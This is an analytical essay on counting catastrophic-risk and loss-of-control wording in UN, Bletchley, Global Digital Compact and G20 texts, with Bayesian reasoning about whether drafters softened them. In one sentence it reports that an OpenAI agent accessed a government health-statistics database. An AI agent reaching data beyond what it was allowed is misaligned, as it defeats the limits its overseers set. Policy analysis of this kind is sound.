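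Bengio's speech runs to about 1,300 words in the United Nations transcript and has roughly 0.8 core-list hits per 1,000 words. This is close to the rates for the Bletchley Declaration (0.88) and the 25 speakers of 2023 (about 0.8), but the content behind these rates differs greatly. The 2023 rate includes a denial by Malta. Bengio told the Council that AI could come to operate "irreversibly outside of anyone's control, putting humanity as a whole at risk", but none of those words is on the core list.

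He added that governments should plan for these possibilities "even if their probability is small". A word count does not capture that qualification, because a speaker who thought the same outcome was almost certain would produce the same number of hits.

Bengio's warning also shouldn't be counted as the Council's. He was an invited scientist, so his speech belongs with the expert texts even though it appears in the record of an intergovernmental meeting. South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, spoke for his country when he borrowed Geoffrey Hinton's image of AI as a tiger cub that may grow into "a predator that devours us" or become a beloved companion. A search using either list of terms would miss this passage, even though it is a government leader's description of a possible catastrophe.

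A year later, on 23 September 2026, the Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France held the Council presidency, and its foreign minister chaired the briefing. France argued that AI makes cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which would bring the subject within the Council's responsibility for peace and security.

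Core-list terms were very likely more common at this meeting than at the 2025 meeting, since one of them was on the agenda. The increase would reflect the Council president's choice of topic, not necessarily concern among members. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned at the meeting that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". An analyst could reasonably count the meeting itself as a sign of attention, as long as they then code the speeches for what each government said.

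### How far the series diverge

The three series differ, but the size of the gap depends on which texts an analyst compares. The Compact is the only negotiated UN text on AI with a complete core-list count. It has zero hits, which chance could explain. The 2023 speeches have four hits in about 5,000 words, so the Poisson interval for their rate is wide, from 0.2 to 2.0 per 1,000 words, and is consistent with either a small or a large difference.

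There is a closer match for the British government. Dowden described the purpose of the Bletchley summit in a speech in New York in September 2023, about six weeks before his government hosted it.

| | Dowden's speech, September 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Words | About 1,600 | 1,135 |
| Core-list hits | 2 | 1 |
| Rate per 1,000 words | About 1.2 | 0.88 |
| Most severe outcome named | "extinction" | "catastrophic" harm |
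| Name for the control problem | "losing control of the machines themselves" | "issues of control" |

The rates are close, and one fewer hit in the speech would have put its rate below the declaration's. The wording differs more. Dowden, speaking for one government, named human extinction, while the declaration, which many governments endorsed, went no further than catastrophe and used a milder term for loss of control. In this case, at least, the host's speech used stronger language than the agreed declaration on the same subject at about the same time.

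The expert series has changed the most since then. In 2026 the UN's panel devoted a whole brief to losing human control, whereas the Compact only promises human oversight and warns of risks "not yet fully known". The Compact is two years older than the brief, so some of the difference must come from what happened to AI in those two years. Only a negotiated UN text from late 2026 or later could show how much expert and negotiated texts differ when they are written at about the same time.

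A simultaneous rise in the experts' texts and the speeches would not be two independent pieces of evidence. The panel published its brief just as the 2026 session opened, and the Security Council met on frontier AI the same week. On the day of that meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Leaders who warned about control that week may have been responding to the same incidents as the panel, or to the panel itself. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that Guterres proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, in his speech. He also said, "The danger is technology without accountability." That sentence contains no core-list term, though he had called runaway AI an existential threat only days before.

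## What a word count can show about drafting

A term such as "catastrophic" can become rarer for at least seven reasons besides drafters removing it or avoiding it on purpose, though commentators often conclude that drafters did one or the other.

| Rival explanation | How it lowers the count | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A different host and agenda | The host leaves the subject out | The terms return when another country hosts the same members |
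| A shorter text | There is less room for any term | Unrelated terms fall in proportion |
| A different kind of document | A ministers' statement on skills replaces a leaders' text on safety | Texts of the same kind show no fall |
| Agreed language | Drafters copy paragraphs that never had the terms | Most sentences match an earlier text |
| An expert body | Governments leave the subject to a panel or institute | Their texts refer to that body, and its reports cover the danger |
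| New vocabulary | Drafters describe the danger in other words | Someone reads the whole text and finds passages that the search missed |
| A term that nobody proposed | There was nothing to remove | The term is missing from the first draft and from delegations' proposals |

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and some still involve a deliberate choice. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, cites sources who describe the United States as hollowing out the G20's agenda months before the leaders' summit. A host that does this can keep a danger out of the final text before drafting begins.

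A text can also include previously agreed language by reference. In their Chapel Hill statement, G20 ministers acknowledged "the G20's previous work on AI, including the G20 AI Principles". Those principles cover safety, but a search of the new statement finds only their title.

### A parallel from climate reports

Jehn and colleagues met the same problem in a much larger set of documents, the reports of the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). In *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* (2022), they counted how often the reports mention different amounts of warming. Over successive rounds of reports, the mentions shifted towards 2°C and below. They think higher temperatures deserve more attention, because the world could still reach them and the damage would be severe.

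The 2015 Paris Agreement could explain why the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change mentions lower temperatures more often, even if the panel never decided to play down the worst outcomes. In the agreement, governments set goals of 1.5°C and 2°C, and they then asked the panel for a special report on 1.5°C. The panel also assesses published research instead of doing its own, so if scientists study the Paris goals more, its reports will mention those temperatures more.

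The search terms are also imprecise. A sentence about the dangers of going "beyond 2°C" counts as a mention of 2°C, even though it is about higher warming, and a passage on a high-emissions scenario may not give a temperature at all. The shift still matters because readers who want to know about 4°C may be badly served, whether or not anyone intended it.

### Retreat or relocation

Two accounts of the recent AI texts agree that safety now gets less attention at political meetings, but they disagree about what happened to the subject. In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, an article for the national security website Lawfare, Kraus (2025) begins by noting that the word "safety" is absent from the G7's 2025 statement on AI. Kraus finds a similar change at the Paris AI summit, the Munich Security Conference and NATO, and in American and European lawmaking. Kraus attributes the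 change to the Trump administration's influence, competition between countries, industry pressure and growing evidence that AI is useful.

According to the Hariri Foundation, safety language moved to technical bodies and the UN. The New Delhi summit, for example, still addressed the most serious risks but moved most of the wording about them into subsidiary workstreams.

Both cite the renaming of the British and American AI safety institutes, so that fact can't decide between them. Other evidence could.

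| Evidence | Expected if governments are retreating | Expected if the work has moved |
|---|---|---|
| Institutes' budgets and staff | They shrink | They hold steady or grow |
| Tests for extreme risks | Institutes run fewer | Institutes run as many or more |
| Leaders' texts | They ignore the expert bodies | They refer to them or act on their findings |
| Timing | The words vanish even if no other body has taken up the subject | The words vanish after another body has taken it up |

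The timing fits relocation fairly well. The Bletchley Declaration led to the International AI Safety Report, and a statement annexed to the Seoul Declaration founded the network of technical institutes. The report and the network therefore existed or were planned before the summits' own texts dropped these terms. Kraus, writing in August 2025, listed the UN's plan for a scientific panel among a few exceptions to the retreat. A year later, that panel was publishing on loss of control.

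The leaders' texts suggest that governments were retreating from the subject more than handing it to experts. The New Delhi Declaration doesn't mention the expert panel, and the United States voted against appointing the panel's members. Governments would have had little reason to do either if they had simply left the subject to experts.

The two accounts may also describe different governments and different risks. Kraus writes about liberal democracies, while the panel has the support of most UN members. Kraus also uses "AI safety" broadly. When the British institute changed its name, it said it would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. That was a retreat from some subjects, but it did not affect work on catastrophic risk.

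The Hariri Foundation suggests measuring governments' appetite by checking which expert proposals they dropped. The UN's High-level Advisory Body made seven recommendations in 2024. Governments adopted two almost word for word, the scientific panel and the policy dialogue, but not the other five, which included a global fund and a UN AI office. This is a good measure of governments' willingness to accept new institutions but a poor measure of how worried they were, since a government can fear a catastrophe and still object to paying for a new UN office.

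### How much one zero should change an estimate

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a piece of evidence on the odds that an explanation is true:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the evidence if the explanation is true ÷ chance of it if the explanation is false)

Finding no core-list terms in an 880-word declaration roughly doubles the odds that drafters softened the text, assuming a zero count is 90% likely if they did. If they didn't, a zero is 46% likely under the Poisson model with Bletchley's rate, and 0.90 ÷ 0.46 is about 1.96.

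| Probability of softening beforehand | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|
| 20% | 33% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 80% | 89% |

Someone who initially gave softening a 50% chance should therefore raise that to about two-thirds. If the terms cluster as in the earlier example with κ at 0.5, the 46% becomes 63%, and the chance of softening rises only to 59%.

More texts strengthen the evidence if governments drafted them separately. Under the Poisson model, three declarations of this length with none of the counted terms would raise a probability of 50% to 88%. If the second and third copied the first, the probability should stay close to 66%, the figure for one declaration.

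The calculation has a more serious weakness, because "they didn't soften it" covers several different situations. The 46% figure holds only if drafters were as inclined to mention catastrophe as they were at Bletchley. If the host had chosen an agenda of skills and investment, a count of zero would be likely even without softening. This invented example treats the two situations separately and starts with all three explanations equally likely.

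| Explanation | Chance of a zero | Probability beforehand | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafters softened the text | 90% | 33% | 39% |
| Same agenda, no softening | 46% | 33% | 20% |
| New agenda, no softening | 95% | 33% | 41% |

The zero now raises the probability of softening only slightly, from 33% to 39%. It is mainly evidence against the idea that nothing changed. The same is true of the absence of "risk" from the New Delhi Declaration. This is very unlikely to be chance, but a new agenda could explain it as easily as a decision to delete the word could.

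### Comparing drafts of the Global Digital Compact

Successive drafts are better evidence because they can show that a word appeared in one version and was gone from the next. The analyst splits each version into sentences and pairs each sentence with the most similar one in the next version. Software can suggest the pairs, but a person should read every pair that mentions a danger and record whether the drafters kept, reworded, moved, inserted or deleted the passage. Before recording a deletion or insertion, the analyst has to search the entire other version, since drafters often move sentences.

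The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) is a good case because several of its drafts are public, including the zero draft of 1 April, which opened the negotiation, and the first revision of 15 May. The table compares risk wording in their introductions and principles, plus one passage on online safety.

| Passage | Zero draft | First revision | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | "the misuse and missed use of digital technologies harms all of us" | No equivalent | Deletion |
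| Introduction | "we are committed to anticipate and mitigate risks" | "our shared responsibility to anticipate and mitigate risks" | Slight weakening |
| Introduction | No equivalent | "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known" | Insertion, unless moved from the section on AI |
| Principle on responsibility | No mention of human oversight | "effective human oversight" | Insertion |
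| Principle on responsibility | Supports "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI systems" | Emerging technologies offer opportunities "if they are safe, secure and trustworthy" | Widened beyond AI and made a condition |
| Principle on looking ahead | "respond to challenges" | "respond to new and emerging risks and challenges" | Strengthening |
| Online safety | "robust risk mitigation and redress measures" | The same | None |

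Between April and May, negotiators added more risk wording to the Compact's introduction, objectives and principles than they removed. "Risk" or "risks" appears once in those parts of the zero draft and three times in the revision. Neither version has a core-list term there, so the adopted Compact's core-list count of zero doesn't show that negotiators toned down its opening pages.

The warning about unknown risks also remained in the adopted introduction. In the United Nations text of the second revision, dated 26 June, the third paragraph still opens with "the pace and power" of emerging technologies, as it does in the first revision. Human oversight also remained in the adopted commitments on AI, which ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity* reproduces. In those commitments, governments also give the new scientific panel the job of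 making "impact, risk and opportunity assessments", so the Compact itself is some evidence for the relocation account.

The fifth objective, the one on AI, changed more than once.

| Version | Fifth objective |
|---|---|
| Zero draft, 1 April | "Govern emerging technologies, including Artificial Intelligence, for humanity" |
| First revision, 15 May | "Strengthen international governance of emerging technologies, including Artificial Intelligence, for the benefit of humanity" |
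| Second revision, 26 June | "Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence and emerging technologies for the benefit of humanity" |
| Third revision, 11 July | "Enhance international governance of Artificial Intelligence for the benefit of humanity" |
| Adopted text, September | The same |

The later wordings come from the second revision, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024) and the adopted annex. "Govern" is a stronger promise than "enhance international governance", which could mean little more than improving what already exists. By July, AI was also the only emerging technology left in the objective. This looks like a real weakening, but a search for risk terms would miss it because none of the five versions contains any.

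Analysts should work from the drafts, not from summaries. Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available* gives the verb in the first revision's fifth objective as "enhance", but the revision itself has "strengthen" in its list of objectives. An analyst who relied on the summary would date the change to "enhance" to May instead of June.

### What drafts leave out

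The published drafts of the Compact show what changed but not who asked for it. The third revision went out under a silence procedure, in which a text counts as accepted unless a delegation objects before a deadline. An objection can reopen a paragraph without the next public draft showing who objected. The G20 finance ministers' statement from Asheville is unusual because its footnote names China. MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026) could therefore report who objected and to what.

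Submissions supply some of the drafting history that a word count leaves out. The Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact — Zero Draft Matrix* (2024) proposes line-by-line changes and gives reasons for them. For example, it asked for the words "global" and "interoperable" in the sentence on the Compact's goal, to protect a single, decentralised internet. Despite its title, the matrix quotes wording from the first revision, so an analyst who relied on the title would compare the requests with the wrong draft. Global Partners Digital's *Submission to the Global Digital Compact (GDC) zero draft* (2024) directly requested agreed language by asking for the Compact to reflect the General Assembly's earlier resolution on AI.

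Even if an organisation's published request matches a later change, several governments may have wanted the same thing, and the organisation may have had no influence.

Negotiators' own accounts can help explain their motives. According to Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact*, the diplomats from Sweden and Zambia who led the talks told a consultation that they had used agreed language where feasible, limited descriptive passages to keep the text concise, and tried to balance the benefits of technology with its risks. Their account directly supports two of the rival explanations, agreed language and a shorter text. But negotiators leading talks also want to appear fair to everyone, and they would be unlikely to announce that they had dropped a warning to please one government.

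Drafts also can't show wording that nobody proposed. Kraus suggests that leaders who want to calm relations with the Trump administration may hesitate to push AI policies it dislikes. A government that expects a refusal might never propose the word "catastrophic", and the first draft would look the same as if that government had never cared about including it. Interviews or internal instructions to delegations might reveal the difference, but governments rarely publish either.

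### Comparing speeches with the agreed text

An analyst can also use speeches and briefings to find out what governments wanted before they compromised. The analyst picks statements made shortly before or during a negotiation by governments that accepted the result, codes the statements and the agreed text with the same codebook, and lists what the text left out. The Chapel Hill meeting is a useful test because three governments' positions are public.

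| Government | What it wanted | What the ministers' statement contains |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No new institutions to govern AI | A call to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing technology; no new institution |
| Canada | Innovation balanced with public trust and safety | "Trustworthy" AI throughout; "safety" only in a list of product data |
| China | The UN as the main channel for standards, within an open, fair and non-discriminatory system | "Open, fair, non-discriminatory" market competition; no mention of the UN |

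The American and Canadian positions come from Stan (2026), *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*. China's come from Vice Commerce Minister Jiang Chenghua's remarks, as reported by the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

Canada and China accepted the statement even though it is closest to the host's position, so its lack of a safety warning is poor evidence that Canada had stopped caring about safety. Matching words also isn't enough to show where the wording came from. Jiang's three adjectives appear in the statement, but they describe competition between companies rather than a global system of standards. They are common in trade diplomacy, so he may not have been their source.

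A word count can't prove that Canada proposed a sentence on safety and failed to get it adopted. IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) reports that members overcame political differences to reach consensus, but it doesn't identify the wording in dispute.

News reports can also credit drafters with words they didn't use. The Carolina Principles, as the G20 adopted them, contain neither "harm" nor "hypothetical", but TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) describes them as favouring rules on demonstrated harms over hypothetical risks. Such wording would have come close to a formal dismissal of extreme risk. The principles do recommend considering "the opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption" and limiting new regulation to gaps in existing law. TechRepublic's description may still be a fair account of American aims.

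### Control terms and matched texts

A control term is a word for a different concern, such as "privacy" or "bias", that the analyst counts alongside the core list. If the control terms fall as much as the core terms, the cause is probably general, such as a shorter text or a new agenda. If they hold steady while the core terms disappear, the cause is more likely to be specific to extreme risk.

Suppose a body's earlier texts contain 4 core-list hits and 20 uses of the control terms "privacy" and "bias", so one in six hits is on the core list. A later text has 12 uses of the control terms and no core-list hits. If the mix hadn't changed, the chance of finding no core-list hits would be (5/6)^12, or 11%. With 20 uses of the control terms it would be 3%, and with 4 it would be 48%. The main advantage of this calculation is that it doesn't depend on the later text's length, but clustering still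 makes the result look more certain than it is.

The Bletchley Declaration lists both bias and privacy among its concerns. The Chapel Hill statement uses "privacy" three times but never mentions "bias". Privacy seems to have remained because the ministers were writing about data, public services and trade, where privacy law matters regardless of views on AI risk.

"Bias" is a poor control for texts that involve the Trump administration. According to Kraus, some Republicans see "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy, and the administration has opposed AI standards on diversity and misinformation. American negotiators might therefore object to "bias" and "safety" for the same political reason, and if both words appeared less often as a result, the drop would wrongly look like a neutral change of agenda. They could also avoid the word "safety" while still worrying about AI-designed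 weapons.

Comparing texts of the same kind and similar length from the same body rules out some other explanations for a difference in counts. The closest earlier match for Chapel Hill is probably the 2024 Maceió declaration by G20 digital economy ministers, although those ministers had a different portfolio. In it, they reaffirmed "the importance of building safety, resilience, security and trust". The chair's statement from the digital economy meeting in Cape Town a year later repeats that phrase, so its mention of safety was previously agreed language rather than a sign of new concern.

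"Safe, secure and trustworthy" was a standard description of AI in 2024. It appears in the title of General Assembly resolution 78/265, in the Compact's zero draft and in a G7 ministers' action plan that Kraus quotes. The 2025 AI task force text, the G20's *Chair’s Statement* (2025), includes the same three adjectives in a longer list. At Chapel Hill, ministers wrote "secure and trustworthy" six times and never described AI as "safe". Drafters who were copying agreed language would probably have included all three words at least once, so the omission of "safe" is much better evidence of a deliberate choice than the absence of "catastrophic". But it is evidence only about the word "safe", and the older phrase wasn't a warning about extinction.

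### Predictions for the Miami declaration

As of 5 December 2026, G20 governments are still negotiating the declaration for the leaders' summit in Miami, so analysts can commit to predictions before seeing the text. The leaders' personal representatives discussed a draft in Washington in early October, according to Коммерсантъ's *На пути к саммиту G20 все идет по плану* (2026). In November, a Russian deputy foreign minister said the draft was built around key economic problems (Карпенко, *МИД России сообщил о подготовке итогового документа саммита G20 в США*, 2026).

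A Russian envoy said in РИА Новости's *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД* (2026) that the draft G20 declaration was at an advanced stage by 4 December but that disputes remained, particularly over trade. The Russian news site Life.ru dates the final round of talks to 11–12 December and describes an American attempt to revise the rule that World Trade Organization members must treat each other equally. Because trade is taking up so much effort, negotiators may prefer to reuse the AI wording from Chapel Hill, which every member has already accepted.

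| Prediction | Explanation it tests | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Most sentences on AI closely match the Chapel Hill texts | Agreed language | Mostly new sentences |
| AI is "secure and trustworthy" but not "safe" | Avoidance of the word "safe" | "Safe" returns |
| AI takes up less than 300 words | A host's agenda centred on economics | A long section on AI |
| No core-list term refers to AI | Several explanations at once | A single valid hit |

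The last prediction is the most likely to be correct and the least useful. At Bletchley's rate, a 300-word passage would have a 77% chance of containing no core-list term. If that chance were 95% when negotiators avoided such terms, finding none would raise the probability of avoidance only from 50% to 55%. Finding one would lower it from 50% to 18%, because someone would have had to propose the word and every other member accept it.

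The test is only fair if the analyst publishes the predictions, the term list and the rule for a "close match" before the declaration appears. For example, a sentence could count as a close match if it shares at least eight consecutive words with the Chapel Hill statement or its companion texts. The analyst should also code the whole AI passage by meaning.

The next G20 presidency, the UK's, will test how much the host influences the group's texts. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham, the British prime minister, plans to use the presidency to broker a global AI agreement. If warnings about AI appear in G20 texts under the UK, with the same members, the previous host's agenda will seem to explain much of their absence in 2026. If they don't, the result will be harder to interpret, because the United States can still withhold its agreement.
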